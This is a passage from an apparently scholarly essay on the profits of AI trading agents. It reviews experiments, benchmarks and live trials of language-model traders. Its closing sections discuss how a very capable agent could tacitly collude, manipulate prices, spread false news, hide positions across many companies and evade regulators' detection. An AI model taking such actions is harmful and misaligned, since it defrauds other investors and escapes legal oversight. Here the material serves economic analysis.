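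The newer models rarely managed this. Their prices ended close to 50 pence in 66% of these markets, compared with 37.6% for all the January teams, and they were confidently wrong in 10.4%, down from 30.3%. A trader who could follow the reasoning would still have found a worthless contract selling for 50 pence. Models of similar strength therefore do not necessarily remove each other's profit opportunities, although later models may reason further than these did.

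Competition among users of the same strategy can remove profits even if the strategy is correct. Dou and colleagues model AI traders that learn from prices and all arrive at the same trading rule. They prove that as more traders use this rule, each trader's profit falls towards zero.

The decline is easiest to calculate if all the human traders are "cursed", meaning that they ignore what prices reveal. Let H be the number of human traders and A the number of AI traders, measured on the same scale. The model's equations then give:

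**Profit per AI trader = constant × 1/(H + A)²**

Each AI trader takes a position proportional to the gap between the price and its estimate of the asset's value. As more AI traders enter, the gap shrinks, so each one trades less and earns less per unit. When there are as many AI traders as humans, each earns a quarter of what the first one earned, and when there are nine times as many, each earns 1% of it. Their combined profit is highest when the two groups are equal in size and falls as their number grows further.

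A company that owned all the copies could avoid this by limiting their total trading, but competing owners could not, because each would gain by trading a little more. The same pressure reduced the value of extra computation in Shimao's model.

### Whether AI traders make new mistakes

If AI traders replaced people but made mistakes of their own, a better AI could profit from those mistakes. Small investors have already begun to hand their trading over to AI. Robinhood, a large American broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as Galanis notes.

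In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created markets in which every trader was a language model. Twenty agents each received 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7. After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and the experimenters told the agents this in the instructions.

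Some models still produced large bubbles. The price was typically about 10.7 away from the true value when all the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and about 10.3 away when they ran on GPT-4o mini. Other models priced the share almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.2 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B and 0.03 for a version of DeepSeek V3.

The agents generally expected recent price rises to continue, and were more likely to sell shares that had gained value than shares that had lost it. People make the same mistakes, and the models may have learned them from human writing. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote in their notes that the share was overpriced and worth holding only until someone else would pay more.

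A better trader could profit from such a bubble. An agent that sold its four shares at 24 instead of keeping them would gain 40, or about a quarter of its initial wealth of 156. It could then sell no more, because the rules prohibited short selling and borrowing. These rules may also have helped the bubbles last. When Ouyang and Sui put two models in the same market, the more accurate one sometimes reduced the mispricing, but in other markets the mispricing was almost as large as with the less accurate model alone.

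Galanis cites a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which more advanced models adapted to weaker ones and exploited them. He also cites an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which AI traders kept prices close to true value while human traders produced bubbles. This evidence suggests that AI traders can create new opportunities, but how many depends on the model, and owners can replace a model that loses money. Ouyang and Sui also found that telling the agents to pay less attention to price trends was enough to shrink the bubbles, so a trader who relied on such mistakes could lose her profits after a single software update.

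### Loans without collateral

On some cryptocurrency markets, flash loans let traders exploit mispricings without capital of their own. A blockchain can treat a series of steps as one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. Within a single transaction, a trader borrows money, buys an asset on one exchange, sells it on another and repays the loan. If she cannot repay, the blockchain cancels every step and the lender still has the money, so she needs no collateral. The mispricing also cannot grow between her purchase and her sale, because both happen in the same transaction.

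Price impact still limits her profit. Many of these exchanges are pools of two assets whose software sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose one pool holds 1,000 tokens and $2 million, so a token costs about $2,000, and another holds 1,000 tokens and $2.2 million, so a token costs about $2,200. Ignoring fees, the trader makes the most by buying 23.8 tokens from the first pool for about $48,800 and selling them to the second for about $51,200, a profit of roughly $2,400. Although she can borrow millions, trading more tokens would reduce her profit, which would fall to zero at 47.6 tokens.

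She also has to reach the pools before anyone else. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, describes trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain that competed by offering higher and higher fees to have their transactions processed first. If two programs can both make $2,400 from the same gap, each gains by outbidding the other until the fee reaches nearly $2,400. Almost all the profit then goes to whoever decides the order of transactions.

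A more intelligent program keeps only the difference between what it and its best rival could make from a trade. If it could make $2,400 from a price gap and its rival could make $2,000, it can win by bidding slightly more than $2,000, which leaves it about $400. It keeps the full $2,400 only if nobody else has noticed the gap. Even then, a rival may see the pending transaction and copy it, unless the program can send it privately.

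### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket, a prediction market on a blockchain, also allows some textbook arbitrage. Suppose a "yes" share costs 55 cents and a "no" share on the same question costs 42 cents. A trader who buys both pays 97 cents, and the software lets her exchange the pair for $1 immediately. The main danger is that after she buys one share, the price of the other changes before she can buy it.

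*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), by Oriol Saguillo and colleagues, estimates from Polymarket's records that traders made about $40 million from such trades over roughly a year. That is about a thousandth of Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025. Polymarket was a small market, so this total does not show what similar trades would earn elsewhere.

Nearly all of the $40 million came from prices within a single market that did not add up to $1, which a simple program can detect. Saguillo and colleagues also looked for contradictions between markets, such as prices that imply a candidate is more likely to win an election than her party is. Finding these requires understanding what the questions mean, so a more intelligent trader should have a larger advantage. But traders had made very little money from them. Either these contradictions were rare and small, or few traders had yet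 learned to find them.

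## What AI traders have earned so far

Language models should be good at finding contradictions between prediction markets, because they can read thousands of questions and compare their meanings. Most tests of AI traders, however, have used shares. Many of the AI traders in these tests made money, but so did almost everyone who held shares while the market rose, so researchers have to separate the traders' skill from the market's return.

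### Returns from holding shares

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses a test called rta-bench-1. ("Beta" means exposure to the market.) The test replays three periods of American share prices: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. A model starts with $100,000 of play money. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies, and chooses what to buy and sell at the next market open.

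Wang analyzed 91 runs, each with one model trading through one period. The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. All were small or mid-size, so the results do not cover the strongest systems of 2026. The table shows the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
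| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| AI models, lowest to highest average | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Average share of the models' money in stocks | 49% | 44% | 57% |

The models beat the market in 2022 because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they moved in and out at the wrong times. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The trend-following rule did better in both rising markets without making any forecast. Much of its 2020 result came from the choice of companies, which are today's largest. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have gained 40.1% that year.

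Wang then divided each run's return into alpha and returns from exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is a weak test. Its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so a model with a true alpha of 5% a year would reach significance only about one time in ten. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any skill these models have in common is probably small.

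The results of individual trades were similar. Half of the 9,101 purchases and sales turned out well over the following week. Wang compared each run's trades with trades in random companies from the same sector on the same days. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected of a trader with no skill.

All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news. Wang tested whether this helped by withholding the headlines from two of the models, and then by giving them headlines about the wrong companies. Their returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 percentage points on average, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 56 companies are among the most closely watched in the world, and the models replied only once per decision, without tools, so a system that investigated obscure companies might find more.

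### Profits that exist only in a backtest

Small mistakes in a backtest can create large apparent profits. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 4 p.m., and the company announces excellent results five minutes later. The share opens at $103 the next morning and closes at $102.90. A backtest that matches news to prices by date would record a purchase at $100, before the announcement, and a gain of 2.9%. A trader who bought at the next opening and sold at the close would have lost 0.1%.

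Wang measured this effect with a simple rule that bought a share for one day after a headline reported results above forecasts or a better outlook, and sold short after the opposite news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 6.7 when he used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points each with date matching and lost 8.3 with the actual times.

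A faster trader might have kept part of the gain. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, earnings news moved the price by an average of 0.40% within about an hour. A trader who waited out that first hour would have earned 0.41% after costs by the next day's close, but this second estimate comes from only 143 events and is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Models may also have memorized price moves from the period they are tested on. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. This memorization did not visibly improve its trading in Wang's test, but it could easily do so in a test with different questions.

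These problems affect much of the published evidence. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 prominent studies of language models that trade. None fully documented when its information became available, what its model might have memorized, how it chose its shares, what trading would cost, and how it selected the version of the agent whose results it reported. Poor documentation does not prove a result wrong, and Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so they are not a representative sample.

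Some of their examples are serious, though. The FinMem paper, which describes an early trading agent with a layered memory, chose the agent's attitude to risk by checking which setting earned most during the test itself, so that setting may have done well only by luck. Costs also matter, as they did for the portfolios in Report2Alpha-Bench. When other researchers reran TradingAgents, a system that imitates the departments of a trading firm, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

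### Choosing shares without knowing their names

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested stronger models and did more to prevent them from relying on memorized data. Their agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. When Step-3.5-Flash could also see company names, it justified buying the chipmaker SMIC by citing a price jump on October 18, a date it could not have learned from the data it received. The researchers therefore replaced every name and date with a code, then asked ten models to identify the disguised shares and dates. The best model succeeded in only 1.5% of cases, even though it was allowed five guesses at the company and an error of up to seven trading days in the date.

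In the main test, ten models from ten developers traded the shares of 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. Half of them beat the index. Zhu and colleagues divided each agent's return into three parts: the market's return, the return from the agent's preferred styles, and selection alpha, which comes from choosing particular shares over others of the same style. The table combines the first two parts and shows averages over repeated runs for five of the ten agents.

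| Agent | Total return | From market and styles | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +51.6% | +0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | +71.0% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | +51.8% | −14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4% | +61.9% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7% | +54.1% | −77.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only agent with positive selection alpha, and it was close to zero, at 0.2% over more than two years. Qwen3.6-Plus made the most money, but all of it came from the market and from investment styles that happened to do well. An investor who looked only at total returns would have thought it was the best stock picker.

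The four agents with the worst selection alpha were also the four that traded most. Each turned over its portfolio 73 to 101 times a year, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.5. The test charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so such frequent trading was expensive and may explain part of their poor results.

Zhu and colleagues also ran 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on earlier prices. The best of these earned slightly more than the best language model, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Luck probably helped the best of the 18, but general intelligence still gave the language models no obvious advantage over much simpler programs built for the task. The language models had no company accounts or news to read, so the test left out the work they do best.

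### Evidence of an edge

Three other studies suggest that language models can find information that prices do not yet reflect. In the most striking, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026), a leading American model searched the web on its own and rated the shares of about 1,000 of the largest American companies from −5 to +5. It did this each night from April 2025 to January 2026. The model gave each rating before the market opened, so it could not have remembered the outcome.

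A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, updated at each morning's opening, gained about 50%, while an index of all the companies gained about 26%. The portfolio's alpha is 0.184% a day in the paper's text but 0.334% in its tables. Both figures are statistically significant, and the lower one comes to about 46% a year.

The model could not identify losers; its 20 lowest-rated shares did not do significantly worse than their exposures predicted. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is usually clear and consistent across websites, while companies disguise bad news and people on social media urge each other to buy shares that have fallen. They do not test this hypothesis.

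Trading costs would reduce the profit but probably not eliminate it. The portfolio replaced 57% of its shares each day, and Chen and Pu count only the spread, which is less than 0.02%. If each purchase and each sale cost 0.05%, trading would cost about 0.057% a day, or nearly a third of the lower alpha. A large fund would have higher costs because its own trades would move prices against it.

Stronger reasons for doubt are that the test lasted only nine months and that the companies with the highest average ratings were Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, which investors closely associated with the AI boom. Chen and Pu's factors for calculating alpha include growth and momentum, but none represents AI companies as a group.

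The market adjustment may also be too small. In their regressions, the portfolio moved less than half as much as the market, which is surprisingly little for shares like these. One possible cause is that they measured the portfolio's returns from one opening to the next, while the standard published factors run from close to close. In the regression that adjusts only for the market, an exposure of 1 would lower the alpha from 0.30% to about 0.22% a day. That would still be remarkable, but the result needs a longer test in different markets.

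Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang gave their models a simpler task in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023. They showed ChatGPT headlines from after the end of its training data and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. The answers predicted the immediate price reaction very well, but it happened too quickly to trade on. They also predicted a slower price movement afterwards, mainly for small companies and after bad news. The result for bad news does not fit Chen and Pu's explanation, under which bad news should be harder to interpret.

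Larger models made better predictions than smaller ones, so capability helped in this case. But the profits were in shares that are expensive to trade, and profiting from bad news requires short selling. Lopez-Lira and Tang report that the strategy's returns fell as more investors began to use language models. This is what Shimao's model predicts when other traders adopt the same technology.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2026), by Jinfei Sheng and colleagues, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after the release of ChatGPT earned 2% to 4% a year more than funds that did not, after adjusting for risk. For a $10 billion fund, that would be $200 million to $400 million a year.

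Sheng and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed over time, so lasting differences in skill do not affect the comparison. However, the adopters may also have improved for other reasons at the same time, such as hiring better researchers. The gains went mainly to large funds and those with AI specialists, so they reflect a combination of software, staff and existing resources. A trader earning the 2% a day conjectured earlier would make as much in two days as these funds gained from AI in a year.

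### Live trading with play money and real money

In a live test, AI traders can't benefit from memory or misdated news, because the events that will move prices have not happened yet. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of 200 agents running on some of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent received $100,000 of play money and was told to beat a fund tracking the S&P 500. From October 1 to 9, 2026, the accounts gained 0.62% in total, while the fund gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 agents beat the fund.

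Seven trading days are far too few to measure skill, and the 200 accounts were not independent tests. All 50 agents running on Opus bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five bought at the same price in the same second, although they could not communicate with each other. Losses on semiconductor companies came to about $112,000 across all the accounts, nearly as much as the total profit of $124,000. With real money, so many agents making the same trade would also have moved prices against themselves, but play-money orders do not affect the market.

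A longer trial shows that returns are an unreliable measure of ability. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded American shares and cryptocurrencies with play money for 30 days in April and May 2026. The researchers measured the agents' profits and how well each agent used its tools, remembered its experience, followed rules and worked with other agents. The ranking by profit changed repeatedly during the month, while the rankings by ability stayed fairly stable. Grok 4.20 earned the highest return in the version of the test with extra tools, although it had the lowest score for using them.

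In the largest trial with real money, only 16.2% of the 3,505 accounts made a profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Customers funded the accounts with the cryptocurrency ether, and for 21 days in February and March 2026, agents running on a Qwen model used the money to trade 12 "memecoins", digital tokens that people buy mostly for amusement or speculation.

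The platform charged 2.3% on every trade, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even. The agents also crowded into the same trades, and in one hour 1,544 of them bought the same token. The result is weak evidence of how agents would do trading shares at ordinary costs. The platform's operator wrote the report, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate its customers' losses.

Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, which traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with play money. These agents lost money even before fees. In a four-day comparison in August, 41% of their completed trades were profitable, compared with 50% for a sample of people trading on the same exchange. The agents typically borrowed enough to trade five times their stake, whether prices were calm or volatile, the same bet-sizing mistake that Elm Wealth found.

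A smaller contest with real money, Alpha Arena, attracted more attention. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six well-known models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost heavily, including GPT-5, which was down more than 60%. The order could easily have been different in another fortnight, because each model had only one account and borrowed money magnified its gains and losses. None of these trials gave real money to the strongest models of autumn 2026.

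### Whether more capable models earn more

If trading profit depended mainly on intelligence, more capable models would reliably earn more. They did in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, and in Galanis's experiment, where a sponsor stood ready to trade with everyone. Tests in ordinary markets show no clear pattern. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 ranked sixth of ten for selection alpha, behind several less prominent models. In Wang's test, a tiny Llama model had a higher estimated alpha than GPT-5.6 Luna in two of the three periods, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the two. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations to several leading models and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

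So far, profit has not clearly risen with capability, but most of these tests could not have detected a moderate improvement. Given the standard error in Wang's study, an AI that truly earned 3% a year more than its exposures would explain would need about 23 years of trading for its alpha to be two standard errors above zero. Running more copies through the same months does not solve this problem, because they all face the same market and often buy the same shares.

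Forecasting ability is easier to measure than trading profit, and AI has made clear progress in it. In 2026, an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and machines estimate the probabilities of future events. To profit in a market, however, a trader must be more accurate than the price, not just more accurate than other forecasters. Even then, the profit depends on fees and on how many contracts other people will sell at that price. The win is therefore evidence that AI has one of the skills needed to trade profitably, but not of how much it can earn.

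Much stronger systems could also trade in ways that these experiments did not allow. Most of the agents chose from a fixed list of assets using public information, and many could act only at set times. They did not build their own data sources, search for new kinds of strategies over months, or place thousands of small bets a day. Wang's 9,101 decisions were too few to distinguish an edge as small as the Medallion fund's on each trade from luck.

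Researchers gain from announcing a profitable strategy, so published studies look better than the average attempt. Published results may also miss the most successful AI traders, because a firm making money from a strategy has good reason not to disclose it. Companies such as Jane Street use machine learning but do not publish how much of their revenue it produces.

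## Ways a very capable agent could get round the limits

Besides forecasting prices and trading on its forecasts, a very capable agent could do its own research, trade in thousands of markets at once, coordinate with other traders, or try to change prices and events directly. Each of these would loosen some of the limits on its profit.

### Trading on one's own discoveries

An agent that lacks information can sometimes create it. Suppose a company worth $2 billion is testing a drug and will be worth $5 billion if the drug works. Nobody can tell from the existing evidence whether it does, but an AI system designs laboratory experiments that determine the answer. The system's owner can then buy shares before she publishes the results.

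A researcher who has run her own experiment knows something that no rival could learn by analyzing public data. She also decides when to publish, so she does not have to hold her position for years while waiting for others to agree. But she still needs money and willing sellers, and other investors must believe her results. Some experiments also take a long time, however intelligent the researcher is. A late-stage drug trial can last years because patients need time to get better or worse.

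The owner would usually earn more from owning such a drug than from trading on it. In the United States, an investor who buys more than 5% of a listed company generally has to disclose the stake within days, which would alert other traders. If she stops at 5% and her buying doesn't raise the price, she pays $100 million for shares that will be worth $250 million, a profit of $150 million. If her AI had invented the drug and she owned the patent, she would gain the whole $3 billion increase, less the cost of the trials.

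Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained why trading on an invention can sometimes earn more than patenting it. His example was Eli Whitney, who invented a machine for cleaning cotton in 1793 and spent years in court defending his patent. The invention also affected the value of cotton, farmland and shipping businesses. Whitney could have bet on those changes before he revealed the machine, and his profits from the bets would not have depended on enforcing the patent.

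Such bets can earn more than the discovery is worth to society. Suppose research shows that company A's drug works slightly better than company B's. Doctors switch to A's drug, so A's value rises by $20 billion and B's falls by $19 billion. The discovery has added only $1 billion to the companies' combined value. But a trader who had bought 5% of A and sold short 5% of B would make $1.95 billion before costs, mostly at the expense of other shareholders.

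Hirshleifer made the same point with an extreme case, quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus* (2009). He asked how much a community should pay for everyone to learn at the same time which future will occur. In his model, where people can only exchange what they already have, the answer was nothing, although one person who learned it before everyone else could still get rich. He also argued that the chance to speculate might lead inventors to do too much research. *Speculative Profits, Innovation, And Growth* builds this argument into a model of economic growth and finds that this can happen when inventors earn trading profits on top of patent income, but suggests it is unlikely in a perfectly competitive economy.

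Some investment firms already trade on their own research. In January 2023, the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research accused India's Adani Group of fraud and share manipulation, which Adani denied. The group's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within weeks. Hindenburg later said its share of the profits from a partner's bets against Adani was about $4.1 million, less than 0.01% of that loss. A richer firm could have made more, but only by borrowing far more shares or finding people to take the other side of its bets.

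### Many small bets at once

A trader can also make a small edge more valuable by using it in many places. Richard Grinold's *The Fundamental Law of Active Management* (1989) gives a formula for this:

**Information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year)**

- The information ratio is a portfolio's alpha divided by the volatility of that alpha.
- Skill is the correlation between the trader's forecasts and what happens. For even-money bets, it equals the fraction of bets she wins minus the fraction she loses.

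Making many independent bets loosens the limits that come from risk and from scarce data. The Medallion fund's reported hit rate of 50.75% implies a skill of 0.015. At that level of skill, one bet per trading day gives an information ratio of only 0.24. With about 18,000 independent bets a year, the ratio reaches 2, and the fund's alpha would be negative in only about one year in 44. A trader with steadier returns can borrow more with less danger of ruin, and by making many bets she learns sooner whether her edge is real.

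Running many copies of an AI system would make great breadth possible, but the formula counts only independent bets. If all N bets have the same skill and size, and each pair of results has a correlation of r, they are worth only as much as this number of independent bets:

**N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

However large N becomes, this number never exceeds 1/r. The table shows the information ratio of a trader with a skill of 0.05.

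| Bets per year | No correlation | Correlation of 0.001 | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 1.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.00 | 1.58 | 0.50 |

If the correlation between bets is 0.01, a million bets are worth no more than 100 independent ones. Extra bets add almost nothing after the first thousand. Doubling the trader's skill, however, would double every figure in the table.

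A clever trader can reduce the correlation between her bets. If many of them depend on the price of oil, for example, she can offset that risk with oil futures. It is harder to offset a risk she does not know about, such as a mistake in her own reasoning that affects thousands of forecasts. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running on the same model, may make the same errors. In the live test by Fayaz and colleagues, all 50 agents running on one model bought shares in TSMC. Fifty copies of an AI may therefore provide little more breadth than one.

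Spreading trades across more markets also does not eliminate trading costs or price impact, and a trader who keeps expanding eventually runs out of new markets.

### Market power

Competition reduces informed traders' profits, so they could earn more if they all traded less. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, a share trades at $50 but is worth $53, and its price rises by $1 for each million shares of net buying. The table shows what happens if two traders know the true value and market makers do not change how they set prices.

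| | Shares each trader buys | Expected price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1 million | $52.00 | $1 million |
| Both hold back | 750,000 | $51.50 | $1.125 million |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 750,000 and 1.125 million | $51.88 | $844,000 and $1.27 million |

Each trader earns an eighth more when both hold back than when they compete. But each would earn even more by cheating while the other held back. Economists therefore expect such a cartel to last only if its members can detect and punish cheating.

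Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning algorithms can earn profits close to a cartel's without any agreement. They simulated two traders that used Q-learning to decide how much to trade each period. The traders knew the asset's value and remembered the previous period's value and price, but they could not communicate and did not know they had a rival. In a market with little noise trading, they earned about 10% more than competing traders would, which was roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

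Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. One arises when there is little noise trading and many investors trade without regard to news about value. The algorithms then use the price to monitor each other. Both trade cautiously if the previous price moved only moderately. If it moved too far, both trade aggressively for a period or two, which lowers their profits, then become cautious again. The researchers confirmed this by adding unexpected orders to the market. The algorithms ignored very small price changes but responded to all larger ones in much the same way. When the researchers stopped showing them past prices, the extra profit disappeared.

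In noisier markets, both algorithms trade too little because they learn to undervalue large orders. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order, and noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The price jumps and the algorithm takes a heavy loss, so it gives large orders a low score and seldom tries them again. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, it makes a large profit and gives large orders too high a score, but it then keeps placing them, and further results correct the mistake. Scores that are too low therefore last longer than scores that are too high. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

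The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, far longer than a trader could wait in a real market. Firms can train their algorithms in simulated markets first, but the algorithms would then have to behave the same way against real rivals.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", since their paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is largely about terminology, because the extra profit is the same whatever one calls it, but the distinction matters legally. According to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcement looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and these algorithms would provide neither.

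How long the profit would last depends more on whether the algorithms punish cheating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to cheat, and comparing the rival's behavior in the two versions. In their main trading test, Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behavior, but the rival did not respond to the cheating, and the cheater profited. With less noise, the rival responded weakly, and cheating was still profitable.

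Language models gave similar results. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against copies of itself. In one version of the market, it earned 15% more than competing traders would, which is about what a cartel would earn. It had learned to order a number of shares equal to the value shown in its instructions, and it traded the same way without a rival. No untrained language model punished a rival in the trading market unless the researchers told it to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The researchers tested few of the strongest models and warn that their results do not show that language models cannot collude.

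A very capable agent that met such traders could earn more by cheating than by cooperating. It would place larger orders while they held back, and take some of the profit they were forgoing. With rivals as capable as itself, it might sustain a real cartel. But a cartel can earn at most what a single informed trader would, which is $2.25 million in the example, however many members share it. Ten competing traders would earn about $744,000 between them, so colluding could triple their profit. However, Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakens as the number of traders grows.

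### Changing prices and events

A trader who profits from a mispricing usually helps to correct it, whereas a manipulator creates a false price and profits from people who rely on it. A trader could also spread false news, break into computer systems to steal or alter information, or cause the event she has bet on. These activities loosen the limits on forecasting, because she no longer has to predict an outcome that she controls. The profit comes from harming other people, and it does not show that prices were wrong beforehand or that she knew what the shares were worth.

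Manipulation can be hard to tell from ordinary arbitrage, as a dispute over Jane Street's trading in India shows. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October*, SEBI claims that Jane Street bought shares and futures to hold up the index while it built a much more valuable position in options that would pay if the index fell.

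According to SEBI's figures in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), Jane Street made 443.6 billion rupees from index options between January 2023 and March 2025 and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures. That left a net profit of 366.7 billion rupees, or about $4.3 billion. SEBI called 48.4 billion rupees of that profit, about 13%, unlawful.

A loss in one market and a larger gain in another would fit SEBI's account but would not prove it, because ordinary arbitrage trades often lose money on one side too. Jane Street denies manipulation, and in a message to its staff in July 2025 it described its trading as basic index arbitrage. SEBI and Jane Street disagree about whether the firm created the gap between the prices or traded on one that already existed.

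Jane Street's main defense is that two reviews in 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined. Jane Street says SEBI reopened the matter after a rival hedge fund complained, and it wants to see the correspondence and trading records behind the decision. SEBI says it has handed over everything it relied on.

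Before any final ruling, SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to deposit the alleged gains, about $567 million according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). The firm deposited the money within two weeks, and SEBI lifted the ban on July 21, 2025. More than a year later, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* describes SEBI's case as still at the investigative stage. In October 2026, an appeals tribunal finished hearing arguments about SEBI's denial of documents and reserved its decision, and the firm still did not have the money back.

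SEBI was also responding to losses among small investors. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents* cites SEBI's finding that 91% of individuals who traded futures and options in India lost money in the year to March 2025. Together they lost over a trillion rupees, or about $12 billion. Most of these losses had nothing to do with the alleged manipulation, but a superhuman trader that took large sums from small investors could expect similar attention from regulators, even if it broke no rules.

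### Legal limits and detection

Three kinds of law restrict what an agent could earn by these routes, and each depends on the authorities finding out something different.

Insider trading laws restrict trading on important unpublished information. In the United States, such trading is generally illegal if it breaches a duty of trust or confidence. European law applies to almost anyone who knowingly holds inside information. The owner in the drug example could generally trade in the United States on experiments she had paid for herself, but not if the drug company had hired her to run its trial. Investigators usually look for well-timed trades before an announcement and then for a link between the trader and someone who knew. An AI that worked out a secret legitimately might therefore look guilty, while one that obtained it illegally might be hard to catch if it could point to thousands of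 public documents that supported the same trade.

To prove manipulation, American authorities usually have to show the trader's state of mind, such as intent to distort the price. They often rely on messages between traders. A learning algorithm may leave no messages, and its owner may not know why it placed an order. The authorities would then have to infer the purpose from the trades. SEBI's surveillance department and its later investigators reached different conclusions about Jane Street from largely the same trades.

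Position limits cap the number of certain futures or options contracts that one trader may hold. They exist partly to stop anyone from buying up so much of a commodity that they can dictate the price other traders pay. Exchanges can enforce these limits without proving intent, but they need to know which accounts belong to the same owner. An agent could make this difficult by trading through many companies.

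Punishment also has to be severe enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. Suppose a manipulator gains $100 million and has a 25% chance of being caught. If she only has to give the money back, she still expects to make $75 million. The law removes the incentive only if she must also pay a fine of $300 million. If a very capable agent reduced the chance of detection to 5%, the fine would have to be $1.9 billion. The required fine would soon exceed what the offender owned, and the authorities would have to rely on prison for the people responsible or a ban from the market.

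Regulators can use AI too, and better detection would reduce the fine needed to deter lawbreaking. A very large profit is harder to hide than a small one, because somebody has to lose the money and may complain. An agent that broke the law might keep modest gains for a long time, but gains large enough to matter to the world economy would almost certainly attract an investigation.

### Winnings as claims on other people

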